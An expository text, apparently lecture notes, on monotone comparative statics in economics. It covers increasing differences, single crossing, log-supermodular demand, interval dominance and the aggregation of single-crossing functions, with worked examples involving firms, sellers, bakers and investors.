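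The firm that makes whole units raises its output from 0 to 2 at a price of 3. At exactly that price, its smallest optimal output is 0 and its largest is 2. When differences are strictly increasing, as they are here, and the parameter falls towards a jump, the smallest maximiser approaches the largest maximiser at the jump. Supply curves drawn under different conventions for ties therefore differ only at the jumps.

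### Approximate maximisers and false reversals

A numerical solver may break exact ties inconsistently, for example because of rounding errors or random starting points. Its output can then show a fall like the one from 1 to 0 in the table. A program avoids this if it scans a finite menu in a fixed order and replaces its current best only when it finds a strictly better option, because the scanning order then acts as a fixed ranking.

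Under strictly increasing differences, the way exact ties are broken cannot make the choice fall as the parameter rises, but approximation error can. Suppose there are two options, 0 and 1, and switching from 0 to 1 raises the payoff by t, the parameter. A solver with a tolerance of 0.1 may return either option when t is between −0.1 and 0.1. It could return 1 at t = −0.05 and 0 at t = 0.05, although the true optimum rises from 0 to 1.

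Payoffs are often flat near their peak, so a small error in the payoff can allow a much larger error in the maximiser. If f(x,t) = −(x − t)², the optimum is x = t, but an error of one millionth in the payoff allows an error of one thousandth in x. Solutions computed at values of t less than 0.002 apart can therefore come out in the wrong order.

Solvers that climb to the nearest peak can make much larger errors. The earlier payoff, tx − (x² − 1)², has two peaks in x both when t = −1 and when t = 1. As t rises from −1 to 1, the true optimum rises from about −1.11 to about 1.11, but a solver that starts on the wrong side each time returns about 0.84 and then about −0.84.

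Such reversals are simple to check. Suppose the solver returns a at t and a lower b at a higher t', and each is supposed to be within ε of the best payoff. If the solver met its tolerance at t, b beats a by at most ε there. With increasing differences, b's advantage over a is no larger at t', so it is at most ε there too. If b's advantage at t' exceeds ε, either the solver missed its tolerance at t or the payoffs don't have increasing differences. An advantage of at most ε is consistent with approximation alone.

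Kukushkin (2013), in *Approximate Nash equilibrium under the single crossing conditions*, points out that under increasing differences the sets of approximate maximisers may rise only in the weaker sense described above. A choice made by a fixed ranking can then fall as the parameter rises. Suppose a firm accepts any option whose payoff is within 10 of the best, and options 0, 1 and 2 are worth 5, 0 and 0 at t, and 5, 0 and 12 at t'. All three are acceptable at t, but only 0 and 2 are acceptable at t'. If the firm ranks option 1 first and option 0 second, its choice falls from 1 to 0.

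Always taking the smallest acceptable option still works, as Kukushkin's 2010 paper shows for finite menus. Let a be the smallest acceptable option at t, and let b be any lower option. Since b isn't acceptable at t, the best option at t beats b by more than ε. That best option is acceptable, so it is at least a, and hence above b. By increasing differences, it also beats b by more than ε at t', so b isn't acceptable there either. A program can apply this rule by evaluating every option on a grid and returning the lowest one within the tolerance, rather than the first one it finds.

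Accepting approximate maximisers can even make the selection simpler. Kukushkin (2013) proves that if the payoffs are bounded above and have increasing differences, and the parameter has a lowest and a highest value, some nondecreasing selection of approximate maximisers takes only finitely many values. For the payoff −(x − t)² with t between 0 and 1 and a tolerance of 0.01, the five choices 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 are enough, each used over a range of t 0.2 wide.

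## How to check increasing differences

Checking increasing differences straight from the definition means comparing four payoffs for every pair of options and every pair of parameter values. There are quicker ways. Shannon and Milgrom developed practical methods for showing that optimal choices rise with a parameter, and Sarver's notes collect several of them. A workable procedure is:

1. Delete every term of the payoff that depends on x alone or on t alone.
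2. Check what remains with a derivative or, if there are finitely many options, by comparing neighbouring ones.
3. If every gain falls as t rises, use −t as the parameter instead.
4. If some gains rise and others fall, look for a way to rescale the payoff, such as taking its logarithm, that leaves the best choices unchanged.

Deleting terms that depend only on x or only on t doesn't affect whether f has increasing differences, because a term in t alone cancels out of the gain f(x',t) − f(x,t) and a term in x alone adds the same amount to the gain at every t. But a term in x alone still affects which option is best, so it must be restored before taking a logarithm.

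### Derivatives and neighbouring options

The test f_xt ≥ 0 applies to payoffs that are smooth in both x and t. Sarver also gives tests that use a single derivative. If x ranges over an interval and f_x exists, increasing differences holds exactly when f_x is nondecreasing in t. This test works even if t takes only two values, such as before and after a tax reform. If t ranges over an interval and f_t exists, increasing differences holds exactly when f_t is nondecreasing in x. This test works even if x must be a whole number, such as a number of factories. For example, if a price-taking firm produces q whole units, the derivative of its profit with respect to price is q, so its profit has increasing differences in quantity and price.

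The cross-derivative test requires the derivatives to exist everywhere. Suppose a household chooses a location x on a street that runs from 0 to 1 and wants to live as far as possible from a factory at t, so its payoff is f(x, t) = |x − t|. The cross-derivative is zero except at x = t, where it doesn't exist. Yet the best location falls from 1 to 0 as the factory moves from 0 to 1, because the slope f_x drops from 1 to −1 at the point where the cross-derivative doesn't exist. A household that wants to live near a school at t has the payoff −|x − t|. Its slope rises from −1 to 1 as t passes x, so this payoff has increasing differences.

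More generally, g(x − t) has increasing differences if g is concave, and g(x + t) does if g is convex. In the concave case, raising t shifts the step from x − t to x' − t to the left without changing its length, and a concave function increases more over a step further left.

With finitely many options, it is enough to check the gain from each option to the next, because the gain between any two options is the sum of the neighbouring gains between them. Similarly, if t takes finitely many values, it is enough to compare each value with the next. For ten options and ten parameter values, this cuts the number of comparisons from 2,025 to 81. But the condition must hold for every pair of neighbouring options, including those far from the current best choice.

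### Reversing the sign of a parameter

Reversing a parameter's sign is another way to show the earlier result that a firm never uses more of an input when the input's price rises. In *Lecture 5*, the firm's profit from z units of the input is pF(z) − wz, where output F(z) rises with z, p is the output price and w is the input price. A higher p raises the gain from using more of the input and a higher w lowers it, so profit has increasing differences in z and p, and in z and −w. With several parameters, we can check each one separately while holding the others fixed, and reverse the sign only where necessary.

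In one of Sarver's exercises, a person with wealth w earns income i at an effort cost e(i). The person's utility is u(w + i) − e(i), where u is concave. Since e(i) doesn't depend on w, it doesn't affect how the gain from earning more changes with w. Concavity of u means that this gain never rises with w. The smallest and largest optimal incomes therefore never rise with wealth, whatever the shape of the effort cost.

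### Sums, limits and averages

A complicated payoff is often built from simpler ones. Some ways of combining or changing payoffs preserve increasing differences and others don't:

| Operation | Preserves increasing differences? | Reason or counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Add two payoffs | Yes | The gains add up |
| Multiply by a nonnegative constant | Yes | Every gain changes by the same factor |
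| Take a limit of payoffs | Yes | Weak inequalities survive limits |
| Average over a random variable whose distribution is fixed | Yes | An average is a weighted sum or a limit of such sums |
| Relabel x or t without changing the order | Yes | The definition uses only the order of x and t |
| Multiply two payoffs | Not always | −x and t have increasing differences, but −xt doesn't |
| Apply an increasing function to the payoff | Not always | The earlier example log(x + t) lacks increasing differences |

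The averages must be finite. A limit of functions with strictly increasing differences may have only weakly increasing differences. For example, xt/n has strictly increasing differences for every positive n, but it approaches zero as n grows, and all options are tied when the payoff is zero. Replacing f by its maximum over a second choice variable preserves increasing differences only under further assumptions about how the two choices interact.

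Being able to add payoffs is an advantage of increasing differences over single crossing, the weaker condition that concerns only the sign of the gain. Quah and Strulovici (2012) point out that the sum of two functions with the single crossing property need not have it. Suppose that moving from option 0 to option 1 gains 3 at t and 1 at t' under one payoff, and loses 2 at both under another. Each payoff satisfies single crossing, but their sum has a gain of 1 at t and a loss of 1 at t'. The second payoff doesn't depend on t, so even a cost that depends only on the choice can break single crossing.

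Sarver uses such costs to show when increasing differences are necessary. Suppose the gain from moving from x to x' falls from 5 to 3 as t rises. If every unit has the same price and the extra x' − x units cost 4 in total, the net gain falls from 1 to −1. Someone choosing between only these two options would then switch from x' to x. So the conclusion can hold for every unit price and every menu only if the payoff before this cost has increasing differences.

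### When the parameter shifts the odds

A decision maker often has to choose x before learning some random quantity s, and the parameter t affects only the distribution of s. For example, a higher t could be a better sales forecast. The choice x doesn't affect this distribution. The payoff once s is known is u(x,s), and its expected value given t is U(x,t).

The distribution of s rises with t in first-order stochastic dominance if, for every number z, the probability that s exceeds z never falls as t rises. Under this condition, if u has increasing differences in x and s, then U has increasing differences in x and t. The proof has three steps:

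1. Fix x' above x, and let g(s) = u(x',s) − u(x,s) be the gain from moving up. Since u has increasing differences, g is nondecreasing in s.
2. Take t' above t, and pair the two distributions of s by rank, the median at t with the median at t', the 90th percentile with the 90th percentile, and so on. By stochastic dominance, each percentile at t' is at least as high as the one at t. So g is at least as large there.
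3. Averaging over all ranks, the expected value of g is at least as large at t' as at t. This expected value is U(x',t') − U(x,t') at t' and U(x,t) subtracted from U(x',t) at t, so the gain in expected payoff is nondecreasing in t.

A baker makes x loaves at a cost of 1 each, and each of s customers buys one for 3 while loaves last. The payoff is 3·min(x,s) − x. Loaf number k brings in 3 if at least k customers come and nothing otherwise, so its expected profit is 3·P(s ≥ k) − 1. If the distribution of s changes to one that first-order stochastically dominates it, none of these probabilities falls, so the smallest and largest optimal numbers of loaves can't fall either.

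Raising average demand can lower the optimal number of loaves. If exactly 10 customers are certain to come, the baker bakes 10 loaves. If instead 40 come with probability 0.3 and nobody comes otherwise, the average rises to 12. But even the first loaf then sells with probability only 0.3 and loses 0.1 on average, so the baker should bake nothing.

A payoff that rises with s may still lack increasing differences. In one of Sarver's examples, a monopolist must choose its output q before learning the state of demand s. It sells at the price P(q,s) and its cost doesn't depend on s, so profit has increasing differences when marginal revenue is nondecreasing in s. This holds if a higher s adds the same amount to the price at every quantity. But a higher s can also raise the price at every quantity while making demand steeper, and marginal revenue may then fall.

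Another of Sarver's examples shows how an investor may put less into an asset after its returns improve. The investor has 80, and utility is the smaller of final wealth and 100. Each unit invested in a risky asset gains 1 with a probability strictly between 1/2 and 1, and loses 1 otherwise. The best investment is 20, which brings wealth to exactly 100 if the asset gains. If the gain rises from 1 to 2 while the loss and the probabilities stay the same, the distribution of returns rises in first-order stochastic dominance. But investing 10 is now enough to reach 100, so the investor cuts back to that amount. The payoff lacks increasing differences in the investment and the return, because raising the investment from 10 to 20 adds 10 to utility when the return is 1 and nothing when it is 2.

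One remedy is to impose a stronger condition on the change in the odds, the monotone likelihood ratio property. It requires the probability of an outcome at t', divided by its probability at t, to be nondecreasing in the outcome. Sarver's results imply that if the same finite list of returns is possible before and after, such a change never lowers the smallest or largest optimal investment, for any nondecreasing utility function. The argument uses single crossing. Athey's *Monotone Comparative Statics Under Uncertainty* (2002) gives necessary and sufficient conditions on the utility functions and probability distributions for several classes of such problems.

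### Menus that rise with the parameter

Let X(t) be the menu at t, and assume that X(t') is above X(t) in the strong set order whenever t' is above t. Suppose a maximiser b at t' is below a maximiser a at t. The two-point argument applies only if b is also in X(t) and a is also in X(t'). The strong set order guarantees both, because b is the smaller choice and a the larger. So a and b tie at both t and t', and the maximiser set rises in the strong set order, as it does with a fixed menu.

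A menu rises in this order exactly when every option that disappears lies below everything on the new menu and every new option lies above everything on the old one. Raising the minimum or maximum of an interval meets both conditions. A payoff that doesn't depend on t has increasing differences, so such a change in the menu can't by itself lower the smallest or largest best choice, whatever the payoff.

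Now suppose the menu changes from {1} to {0,3} and the payoff is −x at both parameter values. The payoff has increasing differences, and the new menu has a higher maximum and a higher average. But the choice falls from 1 to 0, because the new option 0 lies below the old option 1. Raising both ends of the menu doesn't guarantee a higher choice either. Suppose options 0, 1, 2 and 3 are always worth 0, 1, 2 and 0. When the menu changes from {0,2} to {1,3}, the best choice falls from 2 to 1.

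In saving problems, the set of feasible choices usually changes with the parameter. In another of Sarver's exercises, a person with wealth w consumes an amount x now, between 0 and w, and saves the rest at a gross interest rate R. Lifetime utility is u(x) + βu(R(w − x)), where u is concave and β is a positive weight on the future. The first term does not involve w, and the second is a concave function of w − x, so lifetime utility has increasing differences in x and w. Since a rise in wealth also adds only larger values of x to the feasible set, the smallest and largest optimal amounts to consume now are nondecreasing in wealth, even if u has kinks.

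### Rescaling the payoff

Increasing differences is a cardinal condition, meaning it depends on the size of the gains and not only on how the options rank. Let f(x,t) = x/t, with x between 0 and 1 and t positive. The gain from raising x from 0 to 1 is 1/t, which falls as t rises, so increasing differences fails. But the best choice is x = 1 at every t. Multiplying the payoff by t turns it into x, which has increasing differences and the same maximisers.

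Rescaling the payoff with a strictly increasing function does not change the best choices, even if the function differs from one t to the next, as it does here. So it is enough for increasing differences to hold after some rescaling of this kind.

Sarver applies this to a monopolist with N identical customers that sells q units to each at the price P(q). Its profit is NqP(q) − C(Nq), which need not have increasing differences in q and N. Dividing by N gives the profit per customer, qP(q) − C(Nq)/N. Only the cost term, −C(Nq)/N, depends on N. Its derivative with respect to q is −C'(Nq), the negative of marginal cost at total output Nq. For any demand curve, the best quantity per customer is therefore nondecreasing in N if marginal cost never rises with output, and nonincreasing in N if marginal cost never falls.

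The rescaling must not depend on the choice. Dividing by total output Nq instead of N would give the monopolist's profit per unit sold, and a different quantity usually maximises that.

### A seller's choice of price

A seller with unit cost c charges a price p and sells D(p,t) units, so its profit is (p − c)D(p,t). Profit has increasing differences in p and c without any rescaling, because its derivative with respect to c is −D(p,t), which is nondecreasing in p when demand falls as the price rises. The smallest and largest best prices are therefore nondecreasing in c for any decreasing demand.

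The effect of t is harder to sign. For prices above c at which someone buys, the logarithm of profit is

log(p − c) + log D(p,t).

The first term doesn't depend on t, so the best price is nondecreasing in t if log D has increasing differences in p and t. This means that when the seller raises its price from p to p', the fraction of sales it keeps, D(p',t)/D(p,t), is nondecreasing in t. If demand is smooth, the condition is that the price elasticity of demand (the percentage fall in sales per 1% rise in price) never rises with t.

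The condition can also be written without logarithms, so that it covers prices at which nobody buys. A nonnegative function D is log-supermodular if, for every p' above p and t' above t,

D(p,t)·D(p',t') ≥ D(p',t)·D(p,t').

This version also implies that the menu, the set of prices with positive sales, rises with the parameter in the strong set order. Suppose someone buys at the higher price p' when the parameter is t, and at the lower price p when it is t'. The right side is then positive, so the left side is too, and someone buys at both prices under both parameter values. The proof for moving menus therefore applies, provided the seller can make a profit at each parameter value. For probability densities, log-supermodularity is the monotone likelihood ratio property.

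In Sarver's example, demand is p^(−α), so its elasticity is α at every price. Profit has neither increasing nor decreasing differences in p and α. At c = 1 and α = 2, its derivative with respect to α falls from 0 at a price of 1 to about −0.26 at a price of 5, then rises to about −0.05 at a price of 100. But log profit is log(p − c) − α log p, so the gain in log profit from a higher price falls as α rises. The best price is therefore nonincreasing in α. For α above 1 it is αc/(α − 1), which is 2c when α is 2 and 1.5c when α is 3.

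If t multiplies demand by the same factor at every price, taking logs makes log t a separate term, so the best price doesn't change. If t adds the same number of sales at every price, a seller with a higher t keeps a larger fraction of its sales after a price rise, so the best price can't fall as t rises.

Taking logarithms also allows a weaker assumption than concave demand in the earlier problem from Baldenius and Reichelstein, where the seller faces demand D(p − Δ). The best price is nondecreasing in Δ if log D is concave, which is true of any concave demand wherever demand is positive. Exponential demand, e^(−(p − Δ)), isn't concave, but its logarithm is linear, and the best price is c + 1 at every Δ.

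The best price can fall even when demand is at least as high as before at every price. Suppose the unit cost is 2 and ten regular customers will each buy one unit at any price up to 10. The seller charges 10 and earns 80. Now 20 students arrive who will each buy one unit at any price up to 6. Charging 10 still earns 80, but charging 6 sells 30 units and earns 120, so the seller lowers the price to 6. The fraction of sales the seller keeps when it raises the price from 6 to 10 has dropped from 1 to 1/3.

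If the seller served only students, their number wouldn't affect its price, because it would just multiply demand. The same is true of the regular customers. Each group's demand is log-supermodular in the price and the number of students, but total demand isn't. So after taking logarithms, we can no longer check a sum one term at a time.

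## Weaker conditions that still give monotone choices

The two-point argument never uses the size of a gain, only whether it is positive, zero or negative. Single crossing restricts only this sign. It has two halves, which apply whenever x' is above x and t' is above t:

- Strict half: if x' is strictly better than x at t, it is strictly better at t'.
- Weak half: if x' is at least as good as x at t, it is at least as good at t'.

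Together they mean that as t rises, the gain f(x',t) − f(x,t) can go from negative to zero or positive, and from zero to positive, but never back. A positive gain may shrink as long as it stays positive. Increasing differences implies single crossing, because a gain that never falls can't go from positive to zero or from zero to negative.

To rerun the two-point argument, suppose a is optimal at t, b is optimal at t', and b is below a. The gain from b to a is at least zero at t, so by the weak half it is at least zero at t', and a is optimal there too. If the gain were strictly positive at t, the strict half would make it strictly positive at t', and b wouldn't be optimal there. So the gain is zero at t, and b is optimal there too. As before, a choice can therefore fall only between options that tie at both t and t', and M(t') is above M(t) in the strong set order.

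Suppose the owner of the firm that makes whole units chooses between two units and three, and has a utility of −1 divided by profit. At a price of 10, profit is 14 from two units and 18 from three. At a price of 20, it is 34 from two and 48 from three. The utility gain from the third unit falls from about 0.016 to about 0.009, so utility lacks increasing differences. But the gain is positive at both prices. Utility rises with profit, so the owner ranks outputs as a profit maximiser would, and single crossing carries over from profit to utility.

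The earlier results about fixed rankings of the options also carry over because they depend on double ties, but the check for false reversals in computed solutions does not, because it compares the sizes of gains.

Single crossing also isn't symmetric in x and t, as *Testing Single Crossing Property with Stochastic Choice Data* (2025) points out. In the earlier example, the payoff is x/t, with x between 0 and 1 and t positive. Raising x always increases the payoff, so single crossing holds. But it fails when x and t swap roles, because the gain from raising t is zero at x = 0 and negative at x = 1.

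### Every menu, or just one

Milgrom and Shannon (1994) showed that single crossing is necessary and sufficient for choices to be monotone on every menu. For choices that are single numbers, Quah and Strulovici (2010) state in *Aggregating the single crossing property* that single crossing holds exactly when, for every menu Y drawn from X, the set of maximisers in Y rises with t in the strong set order.

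Sufficiency follows from the argument above, which compares only a and b, both on the menu. Single crossing is also necessary, because if it fails for some pair x and x', the maximisers on the menu {x, x'} don't rise.

The smallest and largest maximisers on a single menu can both rise without single crossing. Suppose options 0, 1, 2 and 3 are worth 1, 0, 1 and 0 at t, and 0, 1, 0 and 1 at t'. The maximiser set changes from {0,2} to {1,3}. But if options 0 and 3 are unavailable, the choice falls from 2 to 1. Single crossing is necessary for a prediction that holds on every menu.

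The sets {0,2} and {1,3} do rise in the weak set order, which requires only that each member of the lower set has a member of the higher set at or above it, and that each member of the higher set has a member of the lower set at or below it. *The comparative statics of persuasion* (2022) uses the weak set order as the more natural of the two, and attributes the strong set order's popularity to its clean necessity results. When choices are single numbers and menus are finite, though, requiring the set of maximisers to rise on every menu gives the same condition under either order. In this setting, a rise in the weak set order means that neither the smallest nor the largest maximiser falls, and requiring this on every menu implies both halves of single crossing.

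### What each half does alone

The strict half holds exactly when the smallest maximiser is nondecreasing on every finite menu.

1. Assume the strict half. The earlier proof for the smallest maximiser still works, because all it needs is that a strict gain at t remains strict at t'.
2. Assume the strict half fails. Then some x' is strictly better than a lower x at t but no better at t'. On the menu {x, x'}, the smallest maximiser is x' at t and x at t', so it falls.

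The weak half holds exactly when the largest maximiser is nondecreasing on every finite menu.

1. Assume the weak half. The earlier proof for the largest maximiser still works. All it needs is that a higher option which is strictly worse at t' was already strictly worse at t, and this is the weak half read backwards.
2. Assume the weak half fails. Then some x' is at least as good as a lower x at t but strictly worse at t'. On the menu {x, x'}, the largest maximiser is x' at t and x at t', so it falls.

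With options 0 and 1, the gain from 0 to 1 can violate single crossing in only three ways:

| Gain at t | Gain at t' | M(t) | M(t') | Smallest maximiser | Largest maximiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Zero | {1} | {0,1} | Falls from 1 to 0 | Stays at 1 |
| Zero | Negative | {0,1} | {0} | Stays at 0 | Falls from 1 to 0 |
| Positive | Negative | {1} | {0} | Falls from 1 to 0 | Falls from 1 to 0 |

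The first row violates the strict half, the second row the weak half, and the third row both.

Kukushkin (2009), in *Another characterization of quasisupermodularity*, calls the strict half "meet" single crossing and the weak half "join" single crossing. *Monotone Comparative Statics without Lattices* calls them the "lower" and "upper" versions. Both works prove one-sided results like these for sets of maximisers, using one half of the strong set order at a time. For example, the strict half guarantees that the smaller of a and b is optimal at t, but not that the larger is optimal at t'.

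### The least that is needed for some nondecreasing choice

Only the third row of the table rules out a nondecreasing selection. This suggests a weaker condition: if a higher option is strictly better than a lower one at t, it is never strictly worse at a higher t', though it may become equally good.

Suppose there are two options, 0 and 1, and the gain from switching from 0 to 1 is 0, −1, 1 and 0 at four successive values of t. The gain never goes from positive to negative, so the condition holds. The smallest maximiser is 0, 0, 1, 0 and the largest is 1, 0, 1, 1, so both fall somewhere. Breaking ties by a fixed ranking of the options always gives one of these two sequences, so no fixed ranking gives a monotone choice. But the choices 0, 0, 1, 1 are optimal throughout and never fall. They come from picking option 1 if it is strictly better at the current t or was at some lower t, and option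 0 otherwise. Once option 1 has been strictly better, it can't become strictly worse, so it stays optimal.

A similar rule works for any finite menu. The choice at t is the highest value that the smallest maximiser has taken at any parameter value up to t, so it can't fall as t rises. To see that this choice is optimal, call it a, and let s ≤ t be a parameter value at which a is the smallest maximiser. Let b be the smallest maximiser at t. If b equals a, then a is optimal at t. Otherwise b is below a, so b isn't optimal at s, and a is strictly better than b there. By the condition, a isn't strictly worse than b at t, so a is optimal at t too.

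Kukushkin calls this condition weak single crossing, and gives an example with four options in which neither half of single crossing holds. Options 0, 1, 2 and 3 are worth 0, 1, 2 and 2 at t, and 3, 3, 5 and 4 at t'. As the parameter rises from t to t', the smallest maximiser falls from 1 to 0 on the menu {0,1}, and the largest falls from 3 to 2 on the menu {2,3}. But no option goes from strictly better to strictly worse than a lower one, so every menu has some nondecreasing selection.

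Strict single crossing is at the other extreme. It requires that a higher option that is at least as good as a lower one at t be strictly better at t'. Sarver's earlier result implies that no selection of optimal choices can then fall. The converse holds if this must be true for every menu. If x' is at least as good as a lower x at t and no better at t', someone choosing between the two can optimally pick x' at t and x at t'.

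The conditions and their consequences line up as follows:

| A higher option that is … at t | must be … at t' | Equivalent conclusion on every finite menu |
|---|---|---|
| strictly better | at least as good | Some selection is nondecreasing |
| strictly better | strictly better | The smallest maximiser is nondecreasing |
| at least as good | at least as good | The largest maximiser is nondecreasing |
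| at least as good | strictly better | Every selection is nondecreasing |

Single crossing combines the two middle rows. For a single choice variable, the top and bottom rows correspond to the weak and strong versions in Shannon's *Weak and strong monotone comparative statics*. If the maximiser is unique at every t, the weak version is enough because there is only one selection. Shannon's conditions also cover choices with several components, where single crossing must be paired with quasisupermodularity. Shannon gives ways to check the conditions from derivatives and from the shape of a payoff's level sets, and applies them to loss aversion and an auction.

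### The interval dominance order

Economists often don't need choices to be monotone on every menu. A firm that can produce any quantity from 0 to 100 may face a new minimum or maximum, but it will rarely have to choose between just two quantities, such as 17 and 80.

Suppose options 0, 1 and 2 are worth 0, 2 and 1 at t, and 0, 0.5 and −0.5 at t'. Single crossing fails because option 2 is better than option 0 at t and worse at t'. Even so, option 1 is the best choice at both parameter values whenever it is available, so the choice stays the same on the menus {0,1}, {1,2} and {0,1,2}. The choice falls, from 2 to 0, only when the menu is {0,2}, which skips the middle option.

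Quah and Strulovici (2009), in *Comparative Statics, Informativeness, and the Interval Dominance Order*, introduced the interval dominance order, which doesn't restrict such pairs. Suppose x' is above x and, at t, x' is at least as good as every option in X from x to x'. The condition then requires x' to be at least as good as x at every higher t', and strictly better than x there if it was strictly better than x at t. In the example, the condition doesn't restrict the comparison between options 0 and 2, because option 2 isn't the best of the three at t.

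Their theorem concerns menus that are intervals of X, meaning that they include every option in X between any two of their members. If X is {1,2,3}, then {1,2} is an interval of X, but {1,3} isn't because it omits 2. Under interval dominance, the maximiser set on every such menu rises in the strong set order. The proof uses the two-point argument again. If a is optimal at t, b is optimal at t' and b is below a, then the menu includes everything between them. So a is optimal at t among the options from b to a, and the condition applies to this pair.

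The converse needs the payoffs to have a maximum on every interval between two options. Suppose x' is best at t on the interval from x to x'. If x' were worse than x at t', every maximiser on that interval at t' would be below x'. This would violate the strong set order, which requires x' to be optimal at t' too because it is optimal at t. A similar argument shows that a strict advantage of x' over x at t cannot become a tie at t'.

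Quah and Strulovici illustrate the condition with a firm that chooses the capacity of its plant. Suppose each unit of output sells for 10 and each unit of capacity costs 2. When demand is 10 units, each costs 1 to produce, and when demand is 20 units, each costs 7. Extra capacity that the firm can use therefore adds 7 per unit to profit when demand is low and 1 when demand is high. Capacity beyond demand loses 2 per unit. On any interval of capacities, the best one is the closest to demand, so it never falls as demand rises from 10 to 20. But suppose the only plants on offer have capacities of 4 and 30:

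| Demand | Profit at capacity 4 | Profit at capacity 30 | Better plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 28 | 30 | 30 |
| 20 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

The choice now falls from 30 to 4 although demand has doubled. This can happen because the weaker condition, interval dominance, doesn't guarantee monotone choices from menus with gaps. If 4 and 30 are the only plant sizes that exist, X is {4,30}, which counts as an interval of itself, and interval dominance fails. So one has to check the condition on the options that actually exist.

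More generally, interval dominance holds if, at every t, the payoff rises strictly to a single peak and then falls strictly, and the peak never moves down as t rises. If x' is best on the interval from x to x' at t, it can't be beyond the peak at t. It therefore isn't beyond the peak at t' either, so x' is still better than x. The interval dominance order covers these single-peaked payoffs, which statisticians had long relied on, as well as single crossing, which economists relied on and which allows several peaks.

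There is also a test with derivatives. If X is an interval of real numbers and the payoffs are smooth enough, interval dominance holds between t and t' when some positive, nondecreasing function α satisfies

f_x(x,t') ≥ α(x) · f_x(x,t)

at almost every x. For the plant, α can be 1/7 up to a capacity of 20 and 1 beyond it. If α is a constant, the inequality gives single crossing as well, but no constant works here.

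The test works because a nondecreasing α gives later marginal payoffs at least as much weight as earlier ones. If x' is best at t on the interval from x to x', then the marginal payoffs from any point in the interval up to x' add up to at least zero, so later gains offset any earlier losses. Multiplying the marginal payoffs by α therefore keeps the total at or above zero. Quah and Strulovici use the test for optimal stopping times, where payoffs can have many peaks.

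Quah and Strulovici (2007) show in *Comparative Statics with the Interval Dominance Order* that one can also check the condition from the higher parameter value downwards, if the payoffs have a maximum on every interval between two options. The condition is then that if x is at least as good as every option from x up to x' at the higher value t', it is also at least as good as x' at the lower value t, and strictly better than x' at t if it is strictly better at t'.

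### Sums of payoffs

Adding payoffs can destroy single crossing, and so can adding gains within a single payoff. In the three-option example, the gain from 0 to 1 is 2 at t and 0.5 at t', and the gain from 1 to 2 is −1 at both. Neither gain changes sign, so each satisfies single crossing. The gain from 0 to 2 is their sum, which falls from 1 at t to −0.5 at t', so it violates single crossing. Checking neighbouring options is therefore not enough for single crossing, although it is enough for increasing differences.

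Quah and Strulovici (2012), in *Aggregating the single crossing property*, found exactly when single crossing does survive addition. Let g and h be two gains that each satisfy single crossing. Signed-ratio monotonicity requires that if g(t) is negative and h(t) is positive, then for every higher t',

−g(t)/h(t) ≥ −g(t')/h(t').

The same must hold with g and h swapped. This means the loss must not grow relative to the gain that offsets it. Every sum of g and h with nonnegative weights satisfies single crossing exactly when this condition holds.

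The condition is necessary because giving h the weight w = −g(t)/h(t) makes w·h + g zero at t. Single crossing then requires w·h(t') + g(t') to be at least zero, which rearranges to the inequality above. In the example, the ratio rises from 1/2 at t to 2 at t'. With w = 1/2, the weighted sum is 0 at t and −0.75 at t', which violates single crossing.

Conversely, suppose the condition holds and w·h + g ≥ 0 at t, where g < 0 and h > 0. Then w is at least the ratio at t, and hence at least the ratio at t', so w·h + g ≥ 0 at t'. The same argument works for strict inequalities. If neither g nor h is negative at t, single crossing of each is enough.

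A gain can shrink without violating the condition as long as the loss shrinks at least in proportion. If h falls from 2 to 0.5, a loss of 1 must fall to 0.25 or less. Two nondecreasing gains always satisfy the condition. So do t² + 1 and t³, even though t² + 1 falls while t is negative. The condition isn't transitive, since t² + 1 satisfies it with both t³ and e^(−t), but t³ and e^(−t) don't satisfy it together. So with several gains, one has to check every pair. If every pair satisfies the condition, any weighted sum or average of the gains satisfies single crossing.

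This matters most when a decision maker averages over uncertain outcomes. Consider a firm that sets its output before it learns the state of demand and maximises its expected utility from profit. If it knew the state, a fall in marginal cost would never make it reduce output. To extend this to uncertain demand, Quah and Strulovici assume that:

- total cost rises with output, and falls when marginal cost does;
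- the price falls as output rises, and is higher in better states;
- the percentage fall in price from extra output is no larger in better states;
- the firm's absolute risk aversion decreases with wealth, so that it becomes more willing to take a given gamble as it gets richer.

Producing more is a gamble that demand will be strong. Lower costs make this gamble more attractive and also make the firm richer, so under the last assumption both effects raise the firm's optimal output.

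Quah and Strulovici show that interval dominance still holds after payoffs are averaged over states if the payoffs satisfy interval dominance in the state and the distribution shifts towards higher states in the monotone likelihood ratio order. For example, if the firm must build its plant before it knows demand, such a shift never lowers its smallest or largest optimal capacity when it chooses from an interval.

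Costs that depend only on the choice can upset interval dominance, as they can single crossing. Quah and Strulovici avoid this with conditional increasing differences, which requires the gain from raising x to x' to be at least as large at t' as at t, but only where x' is best on the whole interval from x to x' at t. This condition survives the subtraction of any cost that never falls as the choice rises. If x' is best on the interval after subtracting the cost, it was also best before, because it costs at least as much as anything below it. The inequality between the gains therefore applies, and it still holds after subtracting the cost because the same cost difference comes off both sides.

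A cost that falls with x, such as a subsidy for higher choices, can still make the optimal choice fall as the parameter rises. Let options 0, 1 and 2 be worth 0, 3 and 1 at t, and 0, 3 and −1 at t'. Conditional increasing differences holds, and option 1 is best at both parameter values. A subsidy of 2.5 for option 2 raises its value to 3.5 at t and 1.5 at t', so the best option falls from 2 to 1.

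### Single crossing and attitudes to risk

*Comparative Risk Attitude and the Aggregation of Single-Crossing* (Curello, Sinander and Whitmeyer, December 2025) linked the signed-ratio condition to a standard way of comparing people's risk aversion. One person is less risk-averse than another if, whenever the first weakly prefers a sure option to a lottery, the second does too, and the same holds for strict preference.

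Let U(x,t) be the utility of option x to a person of type t, and call U(y,t) − U(x,t) the gain from y over x. A person prefers a sure option y to a lottery when the average gain over the lottery's prizes x is positive. For higher types to be more risk-averse, this average must stay positive as t rises, whatever the lottery, so every weighted average of the gains must satisfy single crossing. By the aggregation result, this means that each gain satisfies single crossing and that, for each y, every pair of gains satisfies the signed-ratio condition. Since x and y can be swapped, single crossing also means that all types rank the sure options in the same way.

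Suppose the utilities of 0, 50 and 100 are 0, 5 and 10 at t, and 0, 8 and 10 at t'. Compared with a sure 50, winning 100 gains 5 and getting nothing loses 5 at t. At t', the gain is 2 and the loss is 8. The ratio of gain to loss falls from 1 to 1/4, as the condition requires. The person gives up the sure 50 for a chance of 100 if that chance exceeds 1/2 at t, or 4/5 at t'.

Curello and colleagues also correct an omission in the original aggregation theorem, which didn't state that each function must itself satisfy single crossing. The signed-ratio condition only restricts pairs of gains, so a single gain that goes from positive to negative meets it while violating single crossing.

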